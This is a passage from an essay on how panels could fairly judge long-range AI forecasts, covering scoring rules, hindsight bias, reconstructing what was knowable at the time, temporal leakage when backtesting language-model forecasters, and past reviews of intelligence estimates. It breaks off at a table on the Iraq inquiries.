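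Experts are good at explaining why a failed forecast was nearly right. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, studied professional observers of world politics. They tended to reject claims that history had nearly gone another way when those claims threatened their theories, but many welcomed a near miss that let them say "I was almost right". A forecaster who gave human-level AI by 2040 a 95% chance could tell a panel that only a chip shortage had delayed it. The panel might believe her, but her Brier score would depend only on the probability she gave and whether human-level AI had arrived by 2040.

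Outcomes can also expose a mistake that a whole profession shares. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred. A panel of the forecasters' peers might well have called those forecasts reasonable.

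An experiment supports judging people by results. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be accountable for their results, their reasoning or both. They found that accountability for results had long-term benefits. But those forecasters could learn from questions that resolved during the tournament, which they couldn't have done with a question due in 2040.

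### The case for judging the probability

*Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) recounts that four forecasters put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 72%, 91%, 98% and 99% on the morning of the election. Because she lost, their Brier scores were 0.52, 0.83, 0.96 and 0.98. FiveThirtyEight's 72% scored best, but it would have scored worst if she had won. The result is strong evidence against the Princeton Election Consortium's 99%, because a Clinton defeat was 28 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast, but it is much weaker evidence about whether 72% was a better forecast than 60%.

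More elections would help, but only very slowly. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, imagined a series of elections in which the favourite really has an 89% chance of winning, and a forecaster who always gives that figure. She would need 28 years of elections to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone who always says 50%, and 2,588 years against a rival who always says 85%.

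The problem is worse for catastrophes. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) note that the tournaments that made superforecasters famous used questions with roughly a 10% to 90% chance of a yes answer. For much rarer events, they describe the worry that it may take centuries to learn who is well calibrated, and that even then the evidence would come from a single run of history. If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, so judging the event can only reward whoever gave extinction the lowest probability.

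After 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks. The alternative of trusting the best short-term forecasters on long-term risk would therefore not have favoured either side of the debate.

### Noise against bias

Some simple algebra shows when a panel's opinion is a better basis for scoring than the outcome. Let p be the forecast, q the probability that the evidence justified, and y the outcome (1 or 0). Assume that events with a justified probability of q happen a fraction q of the time. The Brier score is (p − y)², and p − y can be split into (p − q) + (q − y), so:

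(p − y)² = (p − q)² + 2(p − q)(q − y) + (q − y)²

On average y equals q, so the middle term averages zero. The last term is (1 − q)² with probability q and q² with probability 1 − q, which averages q(1 − q). Therefore:

E[(p − y)²] = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

A forecast's expected Brier score is the sum of the forecaster's squared error, which a probability verdict is meant to measure, and a term for luck. If the justified probability was 10%, a forecaster who said 15% has an expected score of 0.0025 + 0.09, so luck accounts for 97% of it.

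When two forecasters answer the same question, some of this luck cancels. The difference between their scores is:

(p₁ − y)² − (p₂ − y)² = p₁² − p₂² − 2y(p₁ − p₂)

An ideal judge would put q in place of y. Using the outcome instead changes the difference by −2(p₁ − p₂)(y − q), which gives an average squared error of 4(p₁ − p₂)² × q(1 − q). Suppose a panel's estimates of q have bias b and variance v. Using the panel's estimate gives an average squared error of 4(p₁ − p₂)² × (v + b²). The panel measures the gap between the forecasters more accurately than the outcome does only if v + b² is less than q(1 − q).

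Holzmann and Klar (2021), in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, prove the version of this result for an unbiased substitute and show how much a less noisy one can help. They simulated 1,000 daily forecasts of how much an asset's price would vary. They couldn't distinguish the correct model from its rivals when they scored the forecasts against each day's overall price change. The correct model won clearly when they instead used price changes over five-minute intervals, which measure the same thing with less noise. A panel on AI can reduce noise in a similar way, but nobody can guarantee that its estimates will be unbiased.

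Bias matters more as the number of questions grows. Suppose there are N independent questions with the same q and the same gap between the two forecasts. Luck and the random part of the panel's error average out, but a bias that affects every question remains. The average squared error is q(1 − q)/N for outcomes and b² + v/N for the panel, omitting the factor of 4(p₁ − p₂)² that both share. Outcomes give the smaller error once N exceeds (q(1 − q) − v)/b².

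For example, take a justified probability of 10%, a panel that says 20% on average (b = 0.1) and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (v = 0.01). The threshold is (0.09 − 0.01)/0.01 = 8:

| Number of questions | Error using outcomes | Error using the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0900 | 0.0200 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0125 |
| 8 | 0.0113 | 0.0113 |
| 20 | 0.0045 | 0.0105 |

So even a panel whose estimates average twice the true risk is better than the outcome for a single question, but with nine or more questions the outcomes are better. If the panel's bias were only 2 percentage points, that threshold would rise to 200 questions.

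Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, found a similar pattern in real data. They tried to identify the better forecaster in each of 210 pairs from a geopolitical tournament, scoring forecasts either against outcomes or against an adjusted average of everyone's forecasts. They then checked their picks against the forecasters' results on 30 other questions. Scoring against the average was slightly more accurate when they used up to four questions, but less accurate when they used more. With 30 questions, it picked the better forecaster an estimated 73% of the time, compared with 82% for outcomes. The average came from people who did not know what would happen, so the experiment can't show how a panel would perform in hindsight.

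### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the panel's bias is the same whether or not the event occurs. This is its least realistic assumption, because people tend to see an outcome as more predictable once they know it (hindsight bias). Suppose the judges' estimates move 30% of the way from the justified probability toward the outcome. If 10% was justified, they will say 37% if a catastrophe happened and 7% if it didn't. These errors cancel across many questions, since 0.1 × 37% + 0.9 × 7% = 10%, but not on a single question. After a catastrophe, the panel would prefer a forecaster who had said 30% to one who had correctly said 10%.

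The errors also don't cancel out if the panel meets only after something terrible has happened. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The scientists were acquitted in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to illustrate the danger of judging forecasts only after disasters. In the paper's simulation, one forecaster made the best possible predictions and another added a large constant to them. The second forecaster's average squared error was about ten times as large across all cases (6.96 against 0.67), but smaller in the cases with the highest 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12).

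*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by the probability stated, never by what happened. A panel on AI questions could follow the same principle by choosing in 2026 which forecasts it will review in 2040, and reviewing them whatever happens in between. This can't fully work for forecasts of extinction, because a panel will meet only if people survive. Judges with the same hindsight bias would therefore always mark a justified 5% down to 3.5%.

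The threshold of eight assumes independent questions, but most AI questions due in 2040 depend on how fast the same technology develops. Grimmer and colleagues show that the 50 US states don't provide 50 separate tests of an election forecast, because errors in different states are correlated. If the outcomes of AI questions have a correlation of ρ, the error from using them never falls below ρ × q(1 − q), however many questions there are. In the example above, this minimum exceeds the error from the panel's bias once ρ is greater than about 0.11, so outcomes would never become more accurate than the panel.

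An event verdict may also be wrong. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* discusses a 1964 prediction that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be operating between 1971 and 1991. The prediction could have come true in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Suppose judges are wrong about 10% of the events that happened and 10% of those that didn't. Events with a 10% chance will then appear to happen 18% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1). This 8-point bias is nearly as large as the panel's, and it raises the threshold from 8 questions to about 38.

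Measuring the gap between two forecasters accurately is also different from picking the better one. If 10% was justified, the outcome will favour a forecaster who said 2% over one who said 10% about 90% of the time. The panel in the example, whose estimates follow a bell curve around 20%, will correctly favour the 10% forecaster about 92% of the time. But if the other forecaster said 25%, the panel will favour the 10% forecaster only about 40% of the time, while the outcome will favour them 90% of the time. Organisers who want to know whether companies understated the risk should therefore worry most about a panel that is biased downward.

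### Whether evidence fixes one probability

A more fundamental objection is that there may be no single q to find. Suppose two judges read the same evidence file and agree that the evidence is three times as likely if AI is on course for catastrophe as if it isn't. One judge started at 1%, because very few technologies have ever caused a global catastrophe. The other started at 10%, because nothing more intelligent than people has existed before. By Bayes' rule, the first should now say about 3% and the second 25%. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake, and neither starting point is obviously wrong.

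In philosophy, the uniqueness thesis is the view that a body of evidence supports only one rational attitude. Titelbaum and Kopec, in *Plausible Permissivism*, defend the opposite view, that rational people can sometimes reach different conclusions from the same evidence. They argue that the usual arguments for uniqueness either misunderstand this position or assume what they need to prove. Greco and Hedden (2016), in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology*, defend uniqueness by considering how people use the word "rational". People use it partly to decide whose opinions to defer to, and it would be a poor guide if it applied equally to conflicting opinions. This fits a panel's purpose well, since readers want to know whose forecasts to trust next time, but the usefulness of a single answer doesn't prove that one exists.

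*The Uniqueness thesis* (Tokhadze, 2023) takes a middle position, arguing that the same evidence can never justify both believing a claim and believing its opposite, but can justify more than one probability. On this view, a panel could reject a confident forecast of catastrophe while accepting forecasts of both 3% and 25%.

A panel can deal with the objection by returning a range. Even people who accept uniqueness can allow this, because, as *new argument for uniqueness about evidential support* points out, they can say that the evidence supports one imprecise attitude that includes several precise ones. In the example, averaging the two judges would give 14%, a figure neither of them supports. If the panel instead returned 3% to 25%, it would accept the company's 5% and reject a rival's 0.1%. It could score a forecast by its squared distance from the nearest point in the range, which gives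 zero for 5% and about 0.0008 for 0.1%.

A panel that accepts a range of probabilities can't rank the forecasts within it, so forecasts of 5% and 20% could tie. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants also predicted one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the experts who were best at this put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 1.1%, and the worst put it at 32%. Superforecasters ranged from 0.4% to 7%. A panel that accepted every figure from 0.4% to 32% could do little to tell most forecasts apart. The judges should therefore have to explain which starting assumptions lead to each end of the range, and exclude figures that depend on a mistake.

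### What forecasters try to predict

The choice of verdict also affects the forecasts, because people who expect a panel to judge them will try to predict what it will say. Witkowski and colleagues prove that scoring forecasts by their squared distance from an estimate rewards honesty only if the estimate is unbiased. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10%, but expects the judges to say 20%, gets the best score by reporting 20%. She would have no reason to do this if she were scored against the actual outcome. The timing of the review can also distort her forecast, since she has reason to report a higher figure if she expects a review only after a catastrophe, and a lower one if she expects a review only when there hasn't been one.

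Some evidence suggests that forecasters can still be accurate when asked to predict other people's opinions. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned forecasters to scoring methods. Those who had to predict other forecasters' answers were about as accurate as those scored on outcomes, and both groups did better than a group with no reward for accuracy. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) adds that forecasters predicting others' answers spent as long on the questions and consulted as many sources as those scored on outcomes. It also notes that the experiment was closer to scoring people against a ready-made estimate than to the method its inventors recommend, in which two groups predict each other. The forecasts were all about the near future, so the results may not carry over to judges who will meet in 2040.

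Karger and colleagues note that this kind of scoring discourages people from using private information. An engineer who knows of an unpublished safety failure in 2026 should raise her forecast if the outcome will decide her score. If the judges' probability will decide it, and she expects them never to learn of the failure, she should ignore what she knows. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. Large teams won't help with a company secret, which outsiders have almost no chance of finding.

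A panel could also encourage conformity. Judges who are unsure what was reasonable in 2026 may go by what most experts said then, and forecasters who anticipate this can protect themselves by staying close to the consensus. If the panel returns a range, a company can choose the figure within it that suits its business and still get a perfect score.

Even when a panel judges the event, forecasters sometimes still have to predict the judges. One question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Some of that difference may come from their views about Bostrom, since a forecaster can expect AGI by 2030 and still doubt that he will say so.

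### Which verdict to ask for

Event verdicts are enough when many fairly independent questions will resolve clearly. A probability verdict is most useful for a single important forecast, especially of something unlikely. Organisers should ask for an event verdict as well and publish the two separately. If a catastrophe happens and the panel finds that a company's 5% estimate was fair, the company forecast well but may still have been wrong to accept the risk.

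Asking for both verdicts on easier questions would also help organisers measure the panel's bias. The judges could estimate justified probabilities for short-term AI questions that have already resolved. They must not know the outcomes, because estimates that lean toward what happened can look unbiased on average. If their estimates average 20% and the events happened 10% of the time, the judges are probably biased. With the figures used above, it would take about 40 independent questions for a bias of 10 points to reach two standard errors. This check is much better than none, although a panel that does well on short-term questions may still be biased about catastrophes.

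A capability verdict is the better choice when the event depends on a decision that the forecaster wasn't trying to predict. If regulators ban AI lawyers, an event verdict on whether AI does most legal work by 2035 will mainly reflect the ban. Karger and colleagues similarly ask forecasters to assume that a government adopts a policy immediately, which lets them concentrate on the policy itself. In their example, a carbon tax might work well but look useless because politicians adopt it only after Florida is under water.

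A verdict on what an AI system could do can also help a panel judge the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Suppose a panel finds that a system released in 2033 could have helped an amateur make a dangerous virus, and that nobody tried. Luck was then part of the reason the catastrophe didn't happen, and a 5% forecast looks more reasonable than it would if no such system had existed. But the judges would be ruling on a near miss, and the experts Tetlock studied accepted or rejected near misses depending on which theory they favoured. The panel should therefore establish what the system could do, preferably by testing a preserved copy, before it discusses whose forecast the finding supports.

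## Reconstructing what could be known when the forecast was made

Judges have to establish what evidence was available at the time of a forecast before they can say what probability that evidence justified. Suppose that on 1 May 2020 a forecaster gave a 5% chance that a language model would pass a US bar exam by the end of 2023. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.90, which is very poor, but 5% may still have been reasonable in May 2020.

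### Whose knowledge counts

This example uses an invented forecast and real evidence. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published a paper showing that language models improved predictably with more data and computing power. Suppose the forecaster hadn't read it. On 28 May, OpenAI published its results for GPT-3, which could do many tasks after seeing only a few examples. Some OpenAI staff almost certainly knew those results by 1 May.

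The panel could judge the forecast by what the forecaster knew, what a diligent forecaster could have found, or what anyone knew. Suppose the judges agree that 5% was right given what she had read, that the January paper should have doubled her odds, and that the GPT-3 results would have tripled them again:

| Standard | Evidence that counts | Odds | Justified probability | Verdict on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
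| What the forecaster knew | Her own reading | 1 to 19 | 5% | Right |
| What a diligent forecaster could have found | Her reading and the January paper | 2 to 19 | 9.5% | Somewhat low |
| What anyone knew | All of that and the unpublished GPT-3 results | 6 to 19 | 24% | Far too low |

Courts usually judge people by a standard between what they actually knew and what anyone knew. Counting only what they knew would reward people who read nothing, and counting what anyone knew would blame them for not knowing other people's secrets. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, explain that US courts judge negligence by what the defendant should have known at the time, whatever people learned later. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), a case about defective products, the European Court of Justice held that advanced scientific knowledge counts against a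 manufacturer only if it was accessible when the product went on sale.

A panel should probably use the diligent forecaster as its normal standard and say roughly how much work diligence involves, such as a week's research in public sources. A company forecasting the risks of its own systems should also be judged on what its staff knew. If its safety team recorded a serious failure in 2026 and its published 5% estimate ignored it, the omission counts against the company but not against an outsider who also said 5%. The figure based on everything anyone knew at the time is still worth reporting. In the example, the difference between 9.5% and 24% shows how much secrecy affected outside forecasters' estimates.

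### Building the evidence file

The natural cutoff date is the day of the forecast. The file for the bar exam forecast might look like this:

| Part of the file | What goes in | What stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Archived pages | Copies of papers, company posts and news that an archive captured by 1 May 2020 | Today's versions of the same pages |
| Dated data | Benchmark scores as published by then | Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test that first appeared in September 2020 |
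| Other people's forecasts | Predictions from the time, with the reasons people gave | Explanations that they added later |
| Access log | Who could see each item and from what date: the January paper was public, and the GPT-3 results were private to OpenAI until 28 May | Guesses about what a lab "must have known", unless marked as guesses |

Forecasts from the time are especially useful because they show how the evidence looked to people who didn't know the answer. For example, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Manifold market on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Traders had been explaining their bets there since May 2023. If some of the evidence is classified, the log should record that it exists, and a judge with clearance could report whether it would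 change the verdict.

A file put together years later can include information from after the cutoff date, even if the web search is limited to earlier pages. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this with 393 resolved questions from Metaculus. They set Google to return only pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. These figures are approximate because a language model graded the pages, and it agreed with human graders on 76% of a sample.

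The information got through in four ways. Some pages had changed since publication, such as a 2017 missile database that now listed launches up to 2023. Others had new material around old text, such as a 2016 article on North Korea that carried a link to news of a missile launch in December 2023. Some dates were wrong, and one page supposedly last updated in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Finally, an omission could reveal the answer. A timeline of US-Iran conflict ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which settled a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

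Google returned later information more often when the cutoff date was older. About 46% of the pages it returned for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained such information, compared with 27% for 2025. Someone who waits until 2040 to collect evidence about 2026 will have to deal with 14 years of changes. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using frozen copies of the web but did not test how well these work.

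Even an unchanged page can mislead judges if they find it through a modern search engine. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently. They suspect that later events influenced the results. A search today for language-model research from early 2020 would probably favour the January paper for the same reason. Judges might then assume that any diligent forecaster would have read it, although it was one of a great many papers on the subject at the time.

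Deleting contaminated pages doesn't fully solve the problem. As Paleka and colleagues point out, an article may have argued for the wrong answer before its author updated it, so deleting it makes the right answer look easier to predict than it was. Revisions to data cause a similar problem. In 2002, Enron restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer hold the original figures.

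The organisers should let people with different views of the question choose the documents for the file, and save it when the forecast is made. They could add to it later only when private information becomes public, and keep those additions separate.

### Hindsight bias

A good file can't stop the judges from knowing what happened. Kamin and Rachlinski measured the effect of such knowledge with 76 Stanford students, who listened to recordings about a drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice or debris could get stuck under the bridge and cause a flood. The city could prevent this by paying an operator $100,000 a year. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring only if the annual chance of a flood was above 10%.

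One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire an operator. A second group heard almost the same evidence at a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told this group to consider only the information available when the city made its decision. At the hearing, 24% of participants thought the risk justified an operator, while 57.7% of those at the trial thought the city should have hired one.

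This was very close to a probability verdict, with an evidence file and a cutoff date. The trial setting may explain part of the difference, since a trial encourages people to look for someone to blame. But participants at the trials also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood, as hindsight bias would predict.

The size of the bias varies a good deal between studies. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of people who don't. For the 1975 experiment that started this research, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones.

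Professional experience does not reliably stop people from judging decisions by their outcomes. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which something had gone wrong. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of "appropriate" ratings for the care fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors rated the trainees' decisions an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly.

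These doctors were rating decisions, not estimating probabilities, so their ratings could have changed even if they thought the bad outcome equally likely in both versions. A panel on AI could make both errors, so after a catastrophe it might also judge the people who had played down the risk too harshly.

### Which remedies work

Warning judges about hindsight bias is the easiest remedy, but it mostly fails. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, though helping people reconstruct how things looked at the time might help.

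Some more encouraging results suggest that an instruction can reduce hindsight bias. Conklin's *I Knew It All Along* (2022) describes an instruction for jurors as promising. In *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, Weber, Albrecht and colleagues asked people to rate the risk that a released prisoner would reoffend, and told some of them that he later committed a violent crime. An instruction to ignore the crime, because nobody could have known about it at the time, reduced the bias among psychology students. Professionals showed no significant bias even without the instruction, but only 13 to 22 people from each group read each version of the case, so the study could easily have missed a moderate bias among the professionals. An instruction is easy to add and worth including, but organisers shouldn't rely on it.

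Asking judges to consider the opposite outcome works better, provided they have to give reasons why it could have happened. Kamin and Rachlinski gave a third group the trial with extra instructions, in which the trial judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of ways the flood might not have happened. This made almost no difference, and 56% still held the city liable. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a fall of 20 percentage points. But Kamin and Rachlinski plausibly suggest that the instructions failed because the students only had to imagine other outcomes, whereas participants in earlier studies that reduced the bias had to state their reasons for them.

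In one of those earlier studies, doctors who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis still showed hindsight bias, but less of it. Two or three alternatives seem to be enough. When people struggle to think of more, they may conclude from the difficulty that nothing else could have happened. Judges of the bar exam forecast could write one paragraph on how extra computing power might have stopped improving models by 2022, and another on how models might have stayed too unreliable for legal questions.

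Hiding the outcome is the only remedy that removes the cause of hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss splitting trials so that jurors decide whether someone was negligent before they hear about the harm. They think this may be the only way to eliminate the bias completely, but jurors would probably guess from the fact that there is a trial that there had been an accident.

### When judges already know the outcome

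Some AI outcomes can be hidden from panelists. Many lawyers or economists would not know whether a particular model reached a particular score in 2022, so they could judge a forecast about it fairly. But everyone on a panel in 2040 will know whether human-level AI has arrived, so that outcome can't be hidden.

The date of a meeting can also reveal the outcome. If a panel meets in 2035 to judge forecasts that something will happen by 2040, its members can infer that it has already happened. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in a set of past questions used to test AI forecasters. At least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early, so anyone who knew the date of the test could deduce their answers. A panel avoids this by meeting on a fixed date after the deadline.

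For less famous questions, organisers could mix in false outcomes, as Caplan and colleagues did. Half the judges would read that the event happened and half that it didn't. The difference between their answers measures the bias, and under a simple assumption it can also be used to correct it. Let q be the justified probability, and suppose again that judges' estimates move part of the way toward the outcome, here a fraction λ:

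Average estimate after "yes": h₁ = q + λ(1 − q)

Average estimate after "no": h₀ = q − λq

Subtracting the second from the first gives h₁ − h₀ = λ, so q = h₀/(1 − λ). If the averages are 37% and 7%, as in the earlier catastrophe example, the panel can recover λ = 0.3 and a justified probability of 0.07/0.7, or 10%. Averaging the two groups' answers would give 22%.

The correction assumes that both endings shift judgments by the same amount. The shifts of 31 and 28 points among the anaesthetists are roughly consistent with this, although the points were not probabilities. The correction also assumes that judges believe the ending they are given. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, could show groups of doctors one real psychiatric case with three different endings (a suicide, a homicide and no incident) because the doctors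 had no obvious way of knowing which was true. Judges should consent beforehand to the possibility of reading a false ending, and learn the true one afterwards.

For famous events, the best substitute is to grade the reasoning early. A panel could meet in 2027 to review forecasts made in 2026 about 2040, decide what range of probabilities the evidence supported, and seal its answer. Its members can't be biased by an outcome that hasn't happened, but they may share the blind spots of their time, and they won't know what the labs were keeping secret. A second panel in 2040 could consider any secrets that had come out by then and judge how far that information would have moved the range. It would still have some hindsight bias, but it would answer a much narrower question and could compare its verdict with the earlier one.

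### What AI models know about the past

Researchers who test AI forecasters on past questions have a similar problem, because a model may have learned the answers in training. One response is a prompt in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) that tells a model to assume it never learned anything from after a given year, even if the information feels obvious.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether models can ignore later events when told to. They gave nine models questions from 2023 to 2025 and told them to use only what people knew before January 2023. Without the instruction, the models did much better on questions whose answers could have been in their training data than on later ones. The instruction closed 48% of this gap. When models wrote out their reasoning, those trained to reason had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.097 against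 0.067 in Brier score), even though 98.8% of their reasoning contained no reference to later events. So even if a model's explanation doesn't mention the outcome, judges can't assume the model ignored it.

Some of the remaining gap may not come from leaked answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their training data ended, so none could have learned the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, probably because their background knowledge was fresher. Li and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations by comparing two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, scored 0.204. But DeepSeek's later data would have given it fresher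 background knowledge as well as answers.

A small leak can greatly reduce a model's measured error. Suppose that without leaked information a model would give a 40% chance to something that then happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a leak moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, its score falls to 0.09, a quarter of what it was. When El Lahib and colleagues gave a model pages from their searches, its average Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that contained strong clues or the answer. But they chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so the effect on a typical question would be smaller.

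### Old models as judges

A model whose training ended before the outcome is the closest thing to a judge who can't know what happened. A model preserved from 2026 would therefore be useful for judging a forecast made that year, even though it may be a poor judge of events in 2040. Organisers could give it the frozen evidence file, turn off its web access, and ask what probability the file supports.

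Organisers who use a language model to reconstruct what could be known would need to check when its training really ended. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. This may have been a lucky guess, since people were already discussing a visit in October. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a few months' margin after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date, which is safer. Even then, a developer can add later facts to the standing instructions that a model receives, so organisers should preserve those instructions.

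Old models may also be too weak to judge forecasts. The models available in May 2020 could not have weighed the evidence about the bar exam sensibly. Developers could train a stronger model using only text from before that date, but like anyone assembling an evidence file, they would have to find web pages with reliable dates. A model from 2026 would be a much more capable judge of forecasts made that year, though it might just repeat the human forecasts in its training data.

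Organisers can also use an old model to estimate how much leaked answers improve a newer model's score. Suppose the newer model has a Brier score of 0.12 on questions from before its training cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, while an old model that could not have learned either set of answers scores 0.21 and 0.24. The old model's gap of 0.03 estimates how much the scores would differ without leaks, which leaves 0.05 of the newer model's 0.08 gap as the estimated leak. Zhang and Stadie warn that this overstates the leak if the old model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge as the newer one does. They applied their methods to leading models and found no significant leakage, at the cutoffs they tested, in five models whose raw scores had looked suspicious.

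## How intelligence estimates and climate projections were reviewed

Between 1955 and 1962, US intelligence agencies wrote about 150 "validity studies" that reviewed their own earlier estimates. An estimate is a formal assessment of what a foreign country could do and probably would do. In most of the studies, the reviewers concluded that the estimates had held up, but they had no clear common method. They roughly sorted judgments into valid, flawed and too early to tell, and gave no percentages.

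One study shows how easily reviewers can confuse an event verdict with a probability verdict. In 1956 the agencies gave a somewhat better than even chance of a settlement in Algeria within 12 months. No settlement came, and a year later the reviewers called the estimate incorrect. The outcome alone could hardly justify that conclusion, because the odds were so close to even. The reviewers had better grounds in two mistakes they thought the analysts had made, overestimating France's willingness to face the situation and missing its government's turn to the right. Both would have made the original probability too high. The reviewers also blamed the armed intervention at Suez, which the analysts had not foreseen, but that could have been bad luck.

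### The CIA's Senior Review Panel

In December 1983 the CIA's Senior Review Panel completed a study of intelligence judgments that had preceded major failures, such as the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979. The CIA's *Senior Review Panel Review of Estimates* (1984) lists the four members as a former ambassador, a retired general, a former assistant secretary of state and a scientist. They reported to the agency's director through the chairman of the council that produced the estimates, according to the CIA's *Senior Review Panel*.

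The panel's main criticism was of "single-outcome forecasting", in which an estimate concentrates on one possibility and neglects the others. CIA's *Intelligence Estimates on Iran, in Senior Review Panel Report* (1984), a follow-up memo to the director, describes an August 1978 draft estimate titled *Iran: Continuity Through 1985*. The draft avoided serious discussion of any alternative to the Shah's rule. Analysts had asked what would happen if he died, but until November 1978 they did not consider that he might be overthrown.

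This is a good way to limit hindsight, because judges can check whether an estimate covered other outcomes without knowing which one occurred. The memo relies more on hindsight when it criticises the lack of medical analysis, because the Shah had kept his cancer secret. Reports that he often seemed depressed and fatalistic are better evidence against the analysts, because they could have read those reports at the time.

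The panel could read secret documents, including the draft on Iran that the agencies never approved, but one member later found a briefing paper from September 1978 that the panel had not seen. It predicted that the Shah would probably survive the challenge to his rule and did not mention a possible overthrow. The paper supported the panel's conclusion, but a different missed document might have weakened it.

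The analysts whom the panel criticised seem to have had no formal right of reply. Some were able to give their side later, in a six-day training course described in CIA's *Intelligence Successes and Failures* (1984). The 18 students heard a presentation of the panel's findings, then studied individual failures and interviewed people involved, including the division chief who had been responsible for Iran. Their reading included defences of the analysts. The students generally agreed with the causes they had discussed in class, but this is weak confirmation because they had learned those causes first.

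A study of failures alone can't show which practices lead to failure. Suppose analysts write 100 estimates, 80 of which consider only one outcome, and 10% of those 80 fail, as do 10% of the other 20. Eight of the ten failures will come from single-outcome estimates, even though considering only one outcome made no difference. The judges would have to review the 90 successes as well to discover this.

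The same panel also reviewed 46 estimates from the first halves of 1982 and 1983, whether or not they had failed. The CIA reported that the panel rated two-thirds to three-quarters of them "superior to outstanding" and cited only one failure, a June 1982 prediction that Iran would defeat Iraq. This review gives a much more favourable picture of the agencies than the failure study does. But the panel had at most about two and a half years of hindsight, so it could not have known how longer-range judgments would turn out. It also graded qualities such as readability and usefulness to policymakers, which have little to do with accuracy.

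### Three inquiries into Iraq

The best-known reviews of intelligence concern the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the invasion of March 2003. Inspectors found no stockpiles. In February 2004 Britain set up a review under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, and the United States set up one under Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator. Britain later held the much longer Iraq Inquiry under John Chilcot, who had served on Butler's committee.

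| | Butler Review (2004) | Silberman–Robb commission (2005) | Iraq Inquiry (2016) |
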